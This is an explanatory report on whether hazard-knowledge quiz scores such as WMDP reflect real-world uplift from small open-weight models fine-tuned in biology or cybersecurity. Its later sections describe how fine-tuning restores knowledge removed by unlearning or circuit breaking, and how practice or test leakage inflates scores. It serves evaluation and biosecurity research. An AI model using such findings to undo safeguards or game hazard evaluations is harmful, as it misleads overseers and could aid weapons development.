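# Knowledge scores and practical uplift in AI models fine-tuned for hazardous fields

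## Specialist models, knowledge tests and uplift

A large language model is a program that reads and writes text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a developer sets by training the model on examples. The training text includes a great deal of biology, chemistry and computing, so developers and governments test these models for knowledge that could help someone make a weapon or break into a network. A common test is a quiz, and further training on material from one of these fields can raise a model's score. A higher score does not necessarily mean that the model would give more help to someone trying to do either of these things, which is much harder to test.

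### Open-weight models and specialists

Many developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and give customers access through a website or programming interface, while others publish the weights. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) define an open-weight model as one whose parameters the public can download. They distinguish these models from fully open-source ones because most open-weight releases leave out the training data and the tools used to produce the model. These omissions matter little to someone who only wants to retrain the model, since the weights are the part they need.

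Developers cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a faulty update to GPT-4o, which runs on the company's own servers. It could not do the same with its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports more than three million monthly downloads of that model. The best open models are also close to the best closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute put the gap in cyber capabilities at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

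Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on chosen material. It costs far less than building a leading system from scratch, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A specialist is a model, usually small and with downloadable weights, that has been fine-tuned in one field. Suppose a brewers' guild downloads a model with eight billion parameters, small enough to run on one good graphics card, and fine-tunes it on brewing textbooks, water reports and old trade journals. The model will probably answer more questions about yeast and mash temperatures than before, but its advice may or may not help a beginner make better beer.

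Most specialist models are as harmless as this one, and Tse and colleagues count them among the benefits of open weights because people can adapt a model to a neglected language or a particular profession, and run it where sensitive data must stay on the premises. But people can use the same steps to adapt a model to virology or software exploitation, without the developer's permission. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore calls for worst-case assessments that consider what an open-weight model could do after malicious fine-tuning, as well as what it does at release. A developer can assess this by trying to produce the dangerous version itself, which is called worst-case fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release.

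### Three kinds of fine-tuning

"Fine-tuned on biology" can describe quite different training, and the differences bear on what a higher score means.

One way to make a specialist model is to train a general model further on texts about one field. The model learns to predict each next word, as it did in its original training. Engineers usually call this continued pretraining, and some keep the word fine-tuning for the later stages. *StatLLaMA* (2026), which describes a specialist model in statistics, credits this kind of training with teaching the vocabulary, background and some of the reasoning patterns of a field. It adds that a model also needs other training to carry out explicit tasks.

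Training on question-and-answer pairs supplies some of that. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) defines supervised fine-tuning as training a model on selected inputs together with the outputs it should give. The guild might collect a thousand letters from home brewers ("why has my beer gone sour?") and pair each with an expert's reply. In distillation, a stronger model writes the replies and a smaller model learns from them. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. They add that distillation spreads abilities that some other model already has, and cannot by itself push the best models further.

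A developer can also train a model on its own attempts at tasks. In this method, called reinforcement learning, a checker decides whether each attempt worked, and the training makes successful behaviour more likely. The task must therefore have an outcome that a person or a program can check. For the guild, the checker might be a fermentation simulator that reports whether a proposed recipe reaches the intended strength. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, the 2025 study behind the gpt-oss test, used reinforcement learning with web browsing for the biology tasks and a coding environment for the security tasks. This method rewards the model for completing a task, whereas training on texts rewards it for predicting the next word, which a model can learn to do very well without ever completing a task in the field.

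A single specialist model can go through all of these. *MDAgent2* (2026) describes an eight-billion-parameter model for molecular dynamics, the computer simulation of how atoms move. Its developers first trained it on texts from the field, mixed with general material to preserve its ordinary language ability. They then trained it on instruction-and-answer pairs and a small set of coding tasks, and finished with reinforcement learning. If a model like that scored higher on a quiz at the end, the final score alone would not show which stage caused the improvement.

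### From the quiz to the laboratory

Evaluators have many ways to measure what a model can do in a hazardous field, and they can rank these by how close each comes to the outcome people worry about. The brewing specialist is again the example.

| Rung | What the test involves | In brewing |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an answer | The model picks one of several printed options | Which of these four yeasts works best in the cold? |
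| Writing an answer | The model composes a reply and a grader marks it | Explain why lager ferments slowly |
| Finding a fault in a protocol | The model reads a written procedure that contains a mistake, and must locate or correct it | A recipe adds the yeast before the liquid has cooled |
| Completing a multi-step task with tools | The model works with software, sees the results and adjusts | Design a recipe in brewing software and revise it until the figures come out right |
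| Helping a person plan | People write plans with or without the model, and experts mark them | A beginner's written plan for a first batch |
| Helping a person succeed | People carry out the work in a laboratory or on a practice network | A drinkable beer |

A model's knowledge score is the share of questions it answers correctly on a fixed quiz about hazardous or dual-use topics. Dual-use knowledge can be used for both peaceful and harmful purposes. Measuring fault-finding and tool use requires task-level tests, in which the model must produce a working result, such as a corrected protocol or a solved security challenge. In an agentic test, the model acts over many steps and sees what happens. These tests draw heavily on general ability, meaning skills that apply in any field, such as planning and recovering from errors.

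The main break in the ladder, after the fourth rung, separates tests that measure a model from controlled studies that measure people, either at a computer or in a wet laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, makes the same division in its taxonomy of biological safety tests, where multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions and agentic tasks count as benchmarks. Red-teaming, in which experts probe a model interactively for dangerous behaviour, has no fixed place on the ladder because a red team can work at several levels in one session.

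Even tests on the same subject can differ in difficulty and realism. OpenAI removed the options from a published multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols, so that the model had to write its answer. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) quotes the company as saying that it did this to make the test "harder and more realistic". For uplift itself, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) separates knowledge-based uplift from what it calls real uplift, on the ground that an untrained person in a laboratory often lacks skill more than knowledge.

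The rungs may not rise evenly in difficulty, and a model that does well on one may not do well on every rung below it. For example, a model with a search tool may look up a fact that it would have got wrong in a closed quiz.

### Uplift as a ratio and as a difference

The last two rungs measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have. Measuring it always involves comparing two groups. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the usual design, a randomized trial that assigns people by chance to work with or without the model. They concede that "uplift" is a poor name, because some of these trials find no improvement.

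Suppose 100 beginners attempt a difficult task with only the internet, and 4 succeed. Another 100 have the internet and a model, and 8 succeed. The model has doubled the success rate, which is an increase of four percentage points, and 92 of the 100 people who had it still failed. The relative and absolute increases each leave out information that the other provides, as two more hypothetical trials illustrate.

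| Succeed without the model | Succeed with the model | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 100 | 8 of 100 | 2.0 | 4 points |
| 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 2.0 | 40 points |
| 40 of 100 | 44 of 100 | 1.1 | 4 points |

Medical researchers have long faced this problem. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, an extension of the CONSORT guideline for reporting medical trials, recommends giving both the ratio and the absolute difference for any yes-or-no outcome. Ratios tend to vary less between populations with different starting rates, so they are easier to apply in other settings. But when the outcome is rare, a ratio alone can make a small effect look large. Reviews cited in *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* found that only 8 to 20 percent of published trials followed the advice to report both.

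The difference in percentage points converts directly into a number of additional successes, which is useful for judging a threat. Four points means one additional success for every 25 people who try with the model's help, or 40 among a thousand people and less than one among ten. Beginners rarely succeed at hard laboratory work, so the first line of the table is the relevant case when a headline reports that a model "doubles" something. Estimates based on small numbers are also imprecise. With a hundred people in each group, the standard approximation gives a 95 percent confidence interval for that four-point difference of roughly minus 3 to plus 11 points. A trial of 200 people therefore could not reliably distinguish such a doubling from no effect, and the median size of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners was 110.

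The other half of the comparison, what people have without the model, needs as much care. A specialist might help people far more than a search engine does, but no more than the general model it was tuned from. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and public sources already allow. To measure it for the brewing specialist, the guild would need a group of beginners using the original, untuned model. Suppose 4 in 100 succeed with the internet alone, 7 with the original model and 8 with the specialist. The specialist's uplift over the internet is then four percentage points, of which fine-tuning accounts for one.

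Readers also have to check what an author means by "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents several meanings. The research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK institute ties uplift studies to harmful tasks that bad actors might carry out. OpenAI has used the term for changes in performance between one version of a model and the next. In that last sense, a specialist model that beat its parent on a quiz would show uplift even if no person had used either model. According to the guidelines, a sound claim of uplift should name the people, the task, the kind of access they had, the size of the effect, the alternative used for comparison and the period of the study.

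### Why evaluators start with quizzes

Multiple-choice tests are a practical place to begin. A computer can mark thousands of answers quickly and cheaply, and anyone with the same questions can repeat the test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* stresses that benchmark results can be compared across models and over time. This is particularly useful for studying fine-tuning, because a researcher can give a model the same questions before and after training and measure the change in its score.

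A quiz is also safe to run, because the model only picks a letter and nobody handles a pathogen or touches a live network. According to Romero-Severson and colleagues, a laboratory trial can take months to plan and run. Its organisers must find a task that resembles the dangerous one but cannot hurt a beginner who gets it wrong. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) chose four-option questions for their hazard quiz so that other researchers could run it automatically, but they warned that a high score alone does not make a model unsafe.

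The cheapest measurement, a knowledge quiz, is also the furthest from the outcome that matters, which is how well people perform practical tasks with a model's help. When a general model is fine-tuned into a specialist, the knowledge gain is the difference between the two models' scores on the same quiz. The practical gain is the difference in success rates between two comparable groups of people attempting the same task, one using the specialist and the other using the general model. The question is how much practical gain accompanies a given knowledge gain.

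Quiz points count questions and uplift points count people, so a 15-point rise in one implies no particular figure for the other until somebody has measured both on the same pair of models. There is little direct evidence of that kind for small specialist models. Most of the existing evidence covers one rung or two adjacent ones, often with models far larger than any the guild could run.

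## What a multiple-choice hazard score measures

Claims that a model has learned more about weapons or hacking often rely on scores from one public test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Li and colleagues spent more than $200,000 developing it. It has 3,668 four-option questions, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Evaluators usually report the three subjects separately, which is sensible because cybersecurity makes up more than half of the questions and would dominate an average across all of them.

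### Proxy knowledge

Academics and technical consultants started from threat models, which describe the stages an attacker would have to get through, and wrote questions about what a person might need to know at each stage. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, but the coverage is uneven. Only 20 of the cybersecurity questions deal with reconnaissance, the gathering of information about a target, while nearly a third of the chemistry questions test general knowledge of the materials concerned.

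A public test cannot contain the most dangerous knowledge, because publishing it would help the people the test is meant to guard against. Li and colleagues therefore built WMDP around neighbouring knowledge: research that comes before a dangerous capability, topics that border on it, or components that are less sensitive than the whole. The team removed questions that experts flagged as too sensitive. Two more specialists then reviewed each biology and chemistry question for sensitive content, and the team took legal advice on export controls. A WMDP score measures this neighbouring knowledge directly, so any conclusion about hazardous knowledge is an inference.

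Some evidence supports the inference. The team removed 122 biology questions that it considered too sensitive to publish and kept them as a private test. Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model with seven billion parameters, scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones. After the team trained it to forget the subject, both scores fell to about the same level. However, this evidence comes from a single small model, and it only relates scores on one set of multiple-choice questions to scores on another.

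Li and colleagues built WMDP partly to test unlearning, which is further training that removes chosen knowledge from a model while leaving the rest intact. Until then, there was no public test of whether unlearning worked on hazardous material. The method they proposed disrupts a model's internal signals when it processes hazardous text and preserves them when it processes ordinary text. It cut Zephyr-7B's biology score from 63.7% to 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and lowered its score on a broad test of general knowledge by only one point. But the model's score on ordinary virology questions also fell, from 52.4% to 25.9%, which is about the level of guessing. Hazardous and ordinary virology evidently overlap a good deal inside a model of this size, and training a model on ordinary virology textbooks would probably raise its WMDP score too.

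A test made for unlearning is most useful when scores are low. If a model scores close to 25%, it probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help. Li and colleagues warn against reading too much into high scores, because a model may know all the facts but be unable to reason from them to a sequence of steps. They also warn that four-option questions may miss hazards that appear only in larger tests where a model has to complete a task from start to finish, and that a model that has memorised a sentence can pick the right option as reliably as one that understands the concept. Memorisation is a particular worry in biology, where many questions came from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data.

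### Correcting for guesses

A model that knew nothing would still get about a quarter of the answers right. The usual correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or picks at random. If it knows a share k of the answers, its expected score s is k + (1 − k)/4, and rearranging gives

k = (s − 0.25) / 0.75

Correcting for guessing turns a score of 40% into 0.15/0.75, or 20%, and a score of 85% into 0.60/0.75, or 80%. The second score is roughly twice the first before the correction and four times the first after it. The correction also makes gains larger, so a rise from 70% to 85% after fine-tuning becomes a rise from 60% to 80%.

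The assumption is crude, since much knowledge is partial. A model that could always rule out two wrong options but had to guess between the other two would score 50% on average. The formula would convert this to knowing a third of the answers, although the model had only partial knowledge of each. The corrected score is still a better starting point than the raw one, provided that a reader who didn't know the subject would find the wrong options as plausible as the right one.

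### Answering without the question

The wording of WMDP's answer options often gives clues to the correct one. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions. The formula that corrects for random guessing among four options would credit this rule with knowing 28% of the answers, though the rule uses no biology. For example, someone who has never brewed anything could answer a question about why lager ferments slowly by choosing the one long, carefully qualified option over three short ones.

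To find out how far this went, O'Brien and colleagues gave three general open-weight models the four options for each biology question without the question itself. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.7%, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. All three models are much larger than a typical specialist. They were all right on 405 of the 1,273 items, or 32%. Three random guessers would all be right on about 20. Three models with these scores would all be right on only about 180 if their successes were unrelated, so the same items must have been easy for all of them.

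Earlier exposure to the test does not explain Llama 3.3's right answers, because its reported training data ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out. Subject knowledge is a more plausible explanation for some items. Sometimes only one of the four options is a true statement, and a model that knows some virology can spot it without seeing the question. Some of the 405 items therefore do draw on subject knowledge, but a right answer to any of the 405 is poor evidence that the model could have answered the question without the options.

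O'Brien and colleagues made two stricter versions of the test. The first, which they call robust, drops the 405 items and keeps the other 868. The second is a fill-in version with 1,076 questions. The model is given each question without the options, and the evaluator calculates the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers as a continuation, adjusting for length. The most probable answer counts as the model's choice. The team left out 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "all of the above" among the answers. Guessing still yields 25% on both versions, because the model never has to compose its own answer.

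The scores below are percentages for small open-weight models, about the size that people usually fine-tune into specialists. None is a biology specialist.

| Model | All 1,273 questions | The 405 solvable from options | Robust version | Fill-in version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72 | 89 | 65 | 46 |
| Tulu-3 8B | 70 | 87 | 61 | 50 |
| OLMo-2 7B Instruct | 66 | 88 | 56 | 45 |
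| Gemma-3 4B Instruct | 64 | 86 | 54 | 38 |

After the correction for guessing, Llama's score drops from 63% on the full test to 28% on the fill-in version. The whole drop can't be attributed to shortcuts, because removing the items that were easy for three other models would lower almost any model's score, whatever made those items easy. The fill-in method can also miss a fact the model has learned, if the model assigns a higher probability to a wrong answer because of its wording. But the gap is still too large to read 72% on the original test as meaning that a model has learned nearly three quarters of the material.

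Other multiple-choice tests have the same fault. The options-only method comes from a 2024 study by Balepur and colleagues, who found that language models beat chance when shown only the answer options. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues traced much of the difference between models' scores to how familiar each model was with the test format. The *Deep Ignorance* team found only a small effect in their own 6.9-billion-parameter models, where extra training on multiple-choice questions, with biology research filtered out, added about two points to the robust score. But those models had already seen many such questions. A model with less exposure might gain more, and a developer who fine-tuned it on question-and-answer pairs could mistake some of that gain for knowledge of biology.

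### Tests that require every true statement

SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, uses a question format in which lucky guesses are much less likely to succeed. Each question describes a situation and lists several statements about it, and the model has to select all the true ones and none of the false ones. SecureBio has three tests of practical laboratory knowledge in this format. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers routine work, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers troubleshooting in virology, and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers pathogens that biosecurity experts consider a priority.

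Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanies the company's first open-weight model, sets out the scoring rule. Let S be the set of true statements for a question and Ŝ the set that the model selects. Over N questions,

accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[Ŝ = S]

where 1[Ŝ = S] equals one if the two sets match exactly and zero otherwise. A model that finds three of four true statements gets nothing for that question.

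Each question has four to ten statements. Random guessing would get all four right with a probability of 1/2⁴, or 6.25%, and all ten right with a probability of 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.1%, compared with 25% on every WMDP question. The length and style of the statements also help a guesser less, because spotting one suspicious statement doesn't show whether the others are true.

The rule also makes low scores hard to interpret. If a model judges each statement correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, it will get 66% of four-statement questions right but only 35% of ten-statement ones. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on VCT, even with internet access, which does not mean they were ignorant of four fifths of their field. A model that outscores them has done so under very strict marking, and the margin may be different under another scheme.

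Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) allows a rough comparison of the two formats. Meta commissioned a private quiz about laboratory work with biological agents, in which 200 questions had one right answer and 100 had several. Four open-weight models scored between 69.5% and 76.5% on the single-answer questions and between 28.7% and 42.2% on the multiple-answer ones. The two sets had different questions, so the format may not account for the whole drop. The gap between the worst and best models roughly doubled, from 7 points to 13.5, but each multiple-answer score has a margin of error of about eight points because there were only 100 questions.

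SecureBio's tests still use a question-and-answer format. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk for the research group FAR.AI, Cai (2025), who works on the tests at SecureBio, said VCT is limited because it measures only single-turn conversations, with one question and one reply. Reflection likewise cautions that an MBCT score does not establish whether a model can complete a laboratory workflow or improve anyone's experimental results.

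### When ordinary models reach the top

A test is saturated when the models being compared all score so highly that the remaining differences mean little. WMDP's biology section is nearly saturated. GPT-4 scored 82.2% on it when Li and colleagues published the test in 2024. Meta later compared its 32-billion-parameter Code World Model (CWM) with three larger open-weight models from 2025. The table gives the results in percent, with the human expert scores that Meta quotes for SecureBio's tests.

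| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry | WMDP cybersecurity | MBCT | HPCT | VCT (text only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4 | 76.5 | 70.5 | 41.8 | 39.4 | 27.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3 | 73.3 | 61.4 | 47.4 | 48.1 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2 | 65.9 | 69.0 | 38.5 | 33.2 | 25.7 |
| CWM | 78.1 | 64.6 | 63.6 | 32.7 | 31.2 | 23.8 |
| Human experts | – | – | – | 33.0 | 31.0 | 22.0 |

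None of these models specializes in biology. Two, Qwen3-Coder and CWM, are built for writing software, and one of them answers 83% of the biology questions correctly. Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b differ by 0.1 points on WMDP biology, where the margin of error is about two points, but gpt-oss-120b leads by 13 points on VCT. This version of VCT has only 101 text questions and the margins overlap slightly, but gpt-oss-120b also leads on the other two SecureBio tests. Scores on the chemistry and cybersecurity sections of WMDP still have some room to rise.

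Developers' reports from 2026 show the same pattern. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) compares a new general-purpose model with an older one from the same company, Nova 1.0 Pro. Both scored about 82% on WMDP biology. The new model scored 29% on VCT, up from the old one's 15%, and 24% on BioLP-Bench, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, up from 11%. The WMDP chemistry score also rose, from 63% to 71%, but the biology score alone would have shown no difference between the two models.

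Reflection used SecureBio's tests instead of WMDP biology to measure knowledge relevant to biological weapons. It kept WMDP's chemistry section, on which 13 open-weight models scored between 58.6% and 78.2%. Those scores are not directly comparable with Meta's, because Reflection scored whichever letter from A to D the model assigned the highest probability, whereas Meta scored the answers that models wrote out. The harder biology tests are also becoming saturated. All 13 models beat the expert reference score on HPCT, and Cai had already called many biology tests "pretty much saturated" in December 2025.

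Saturation makes it hard to recognise a dangerous specialist model by its score. Llama 3.1 8B starts at 72% on WMDP biology. If a group fine-tuned it to reach 86%, that would be a substantial gain for such a small model, and the group could fairly say it had taught the model some biology. But Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b reach 86% without any such training, so a reviewer who saw only the final score could not tell the specialist from them. A threshold of 80% would also flag Qwen3-Coder, a coding model.

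A specialist that knew vastly more virology than any general model could outscore the general models by at most 14 points, and by less if some of the answer keys are wrong or disputed. Its extra knowledge might not raise its score at all, because WMDP deliberately excludes the most sensitive material. A specialist trained on that material could score the same as a model that had never seen it. Comparing scores before and after fine-tuning is still informative for small models, particularly on the fill-in version, where they start below 50%, but it shows little about how the fine-tuned model compares with models anyone can already download.

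### What a high score does establish

A score in the mid-80s cannot come from shortcuts alone. The best of the three models given only the answer options, without the questions, reached 55%, and always choosing the longest answer gets 46%. A model that scores 86% has learned many facts close to hazardous subjects and can recognise them among answer options written by an expert.

Some developers try to make a model safe by filtering hazardous text out of its training data or by using unlearning, so that it lacks hazardous knowledge. A high score shows that the model has knowledge of the material tested, so the case for its safety has to depend on something else, such as an inability to apply that knowledge. A low score is good evidence only about a model working without sources. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data did poorly from memory but answered well when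 given a passage containing the answer, as a search tool might provide.

Li and colleagues suggest treating a score above some threshold as a reason for fuller evaluation, for example by having biosecurity experts red-team the model. That is a reasonable use of a test that is easy to run. On the biology questions, though, any threshold low enough to flag a fine-tuned eight-billion-parameter model would now also flag many general models and at least one coding assistant.

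## What fine-tuning changes in a model and in its score

Among general models, those with higher quiz scores are usually also better at practical tasks. But a small model fine-tuned to match a much larger model's score is not necessarily as useful, because fine-tuning often raises scores in a different way than making a model larger does.

### Correlation and intervention

A brewers' guild might find that the members who do best on a yeast quiz also make the best beer, because years of brewing improve both. A beginner who spent a weekend memorising the answers could match the veterans' scores, but probably not their beer. The correlation among members would be real, but it would be poor evidence of how much the beginner's brewing had improved.

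An invented example puts numbers on this. Let G be a model's general ability and S its exposure to the field, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that, in percent,

quiz score = 30 + 40G + 20S

task success = 60G + 5S

Larger general models tend to be trained on more text about every field, so we assume that S equals G in all of them. Their quiz scores are then 30 + 60G and their task success is 65G. On a graph of task success against quiz score, these models fall on a straight line, and each extra quiz point corresponds to about 1.1 points of task success.

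A small model with G and S both at 0.3 scores 48 on the quiz and completes 19.5% of the tasks. Its owner fine-tunes it on texts from the field, which raises S to 1 and leaves G at 0.3. The quiz score rises to 62 and task success to 23%. A general model that scored 62 would have a G of 0.53 and complete about 35% of the tasks. The fine-tuned model's task success therefore rises by 3.5 percentage points instead of the 15 expected from the trend in general models.

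This result depends on the small coefficient of S, 5, in the formula for tasks. Nobody could learn that number by studying general models, because S and G always move together in them, so only the sum of the two coefficients can be estimated. The formulas below all give a task success of 65G for every general model, but they give very different values for the specialist.

| Assumption | Task success | Small model before | Small model after fine-tuning |
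|---|---|---|---|
| General ability matters most | 60G + 5S | 19.5 | 23 |
| Exposure matters most | 5G + 60S | 19.5 | 61.5 |
| The scarcer of the two sets the limit | 65 × min(G, S) | 19.5 | 19.5 |

If exposure mattered most, the specialist would be far more useful than we would expect from its quiz score. More data on general models would not show which of these assumptions is right. To find out, someone has to change S in one model and measure its task success before and after.

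Fine-tuning may also damage general ability. If G fell from 0.3 to 0.25 during training, the specialist's task success under the first formula would be 20%, almost the same as before, even though its quiz score had risen by 12 points.

### Evidence for a common factor

The example assumes that general models differ mainly along one dimension. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, examined a similar idea in 77 open models from 21 families. They collected scores on standard tests, including general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming, and applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores on which the models differ most. The first combination, roughly an average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Adding two more, which emphasised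 reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97%.

The same combinations predicted how well models would act as agents. Ruan and colleagues fitted curves to weaker models' results on two collections of multi-step tasks, leaving out the best tenth of the models, including GPT-4. The curves accurately predicted the results of the models left out. This is good evidence that short tests can forecast success at longer tasks. However, one of the short tests, HumanEval, requires a model to write working programs rather than answer quiz questions, and the curves gave it considerable weight on both collections.

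Scores on hazard tests also seem to track general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) computed a general score for 26 chat models from 12 ordinary benchmarks and compared it with the models' WMDP results. The rank correlation, which is 100% when two rankings agree exactly, was 87.5% for biology, 81.1% for chemistry and 86.0% for cybersecurity. (The paper prints these figures with a minus sign because it counts a high WMDP score as bad for safety.) The ordinary benchmarks correlated with one another at only 67.5% on average, but the comparison favours the WMDP figures because they use a combined score, which is less noisy than a single test. The biology ranking correlated even more closely with the amount of computation used to train each model, at 91.1%.

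So a general model's WMDP score largely measures its general ability. Together, the two studies suggest that general models with higher quiz scores should also succeed more often at tasks. But both studies compare finished models with one another, and the models date from 2024 or earlier, so neither study can be used to estimate the coefficient on S.

### Practice at answering questions

Fine-tuning can raise a score without adding much knowledge of the field, because the model gets practice at the kind of question in the test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studied 56 base models, which have no chat training, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. It compared their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For the same amount of training computation,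 models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

The team then gave every model the same practice before testing it again. The models practised on about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant, because the older models had improved, in some cases from the level of guessing.

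The team also created such a lead deliberately by fine-tuning copies of the older models on practice material. The copies outscored the untouched originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' leads. After the team fine-tuned both groups further on practice material, the lead fell to 0.6 points.

Memorised answers probably do not explain these gains. Evaluators usually test two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, in a fill-in format like that of the stricter WMDP test, and in that format the newer models had no significant lead. When the team presented the same questions with lettered options, the newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. A model that had memorised the answers should have had an advantage in both formats.

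Answers leak when a test's own questions get into the training data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call the extent of this "train-test overlap". They report that most models have no public figures for it, and that outsiders cannot measure it because they lack the training data. According to the research reviewed in *BAITBENCH* (2026), searches for exact copies miss paraphrased questions, and test material can also arrive through datasets derived from the benchmark. A developer who trains a model on a test's own questions, as OpenAI did with WMDP questions in its gpt-oss study, needs a different test to find out what the model learned.

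Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues treat practice as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and only leakage as malpractice. That seems right for a developer who wants a model to answer questions well, but for someone judging the threat from a specialist model, both practice and leakage can make the model look more knowledgeable than it is. Their remedy is easy to apply here by giving the original model and the specialist the same practice, on questions from other fields, before comparing them. If the specialist still scores higher, familiarity with the format is probably not the reason.

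### Teaching a model what it never read

Most fine-tuning experiments begin with a model already trained on a wide range of text, so it is hard to tell whether fine-tuning added knowledge or only brought out what was already there. Jain and colleagues took the second view in 2023, describing fine-tuning as usually adding a thin "wrapper" on top of existing capabilities. O'Brien and colleagues quote this passage at the start of their preprint.

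The *Deep Ignorance* models allow a cleaner test, because O'Brien and colleagues trained them from scratch and controlled the training data. Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model's training data was unfiltered. For the others, the team removed documents containing terms typical of hazardous biology. The strong filter removed 8 to 9% of all documents. The weak filter was the same for most of the training, but near the end a second program checked the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The scores below are percentages, and the last column averages four tests of general knowledge and language.

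| Model | WMDP biology, all questions | Robust version | Fill-in version | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 53 | 43 | 36 | 56 |
| Strong filter | 40 | 35 | 24 | 56 |
| Weak filter | 41 | 34 | 27 | 58 |

In the invented example's terms, the filtered models have a low S and a normal G. They do about as well as guessing on the fill-in version.

Practice with multiple-choice questions does not explain the difference, because extra training on them raised the robust scores of both the unfiltered and weakly filtered models by about two points, leaving a gap of almost ten points. The extra training also lowered MMLU scores by two to three points and raised scores on a test of predicting a passage's last word by eight to ten. Even harmless extra training can move general scores in either direction, so an evaluator should measure a specialist model's general ability again after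 fine-tuning.

The team then tried to put the missing knowledge back. It fine-tuned the models on 24,453 scientific papers, including the sources of the WMDP biology questions, which made the material close to ideal for raising a WMDP score. Each run went through the papers twice, a total of 305 million tokens over 10,000 training steps, and took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues still found the filtered models substantially resistant for the whole run. They estimated this resistance to be more than ten times that of earlier safeguards, which try to suppress knowledge in a finished model and usually fail within several hundred steps.

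The team also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, which left the filtered models' hazard scores unchanged. The same text quickly undid circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a finished model's internal signals when the forbidden subject comes up. Encyclopedia articles are very unlikely to have taught that model hazardous biology, so the knowledge must still have been in its weights. Likewise, if a specialist model's score jumps after a little fine-tuning, the original model may already have had more knowledge than its score reflected.

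Fine-tuning can raise a model's hazard score by restoring its general ability rather than its hazardous knowledge. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a version of Zephyr-7B that an unlearning method had damaged so badly that its accuracy on general questions was 26%. Fine-tuning intended to restore the forgotten material raised the model's score on that material by 16.5 points, but it also raised general accuracy to 55%. The paper concludes that the training had partly repaired a collapsed model and had not restored the targeted knowledge. Anyone who looked only at the hazard score would have thought that the knowledge had returned.

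The choice of training texts also affects the score. O'Brien and colleagues compared training on 150 million tokens of the papers behind the WMDP test with training on 150 million tokens of the documents that their own filter had removed and rated most hazardous. The WMDP papers raised scores noticeably more, especially on the fill-in version of the test. Training on these papers is not the same as leaking the answers, because they contain findings and no test questions. But a specialist model trained on them will score higher than one that learned just as much biology from other sources.

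O'Brien and colleagues had another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rewrite the biology papers so that they were wrong, subtly in one version and wildly in another. They mixed these texts into the last part of a filtered model's training, expecting the misinformation to make the model worse at the quiz, but the hazard score often went up. False papers cannot teach correct facts if the rewriting worked, so the team suspects that the texts made the model familiar enough with the language of biology to exploit shortcuts in the questions. That explanation is speculative, but the result is a reason to be cautious about small gains, since a few points can apparently come from biological-sounding text with the facts altered.

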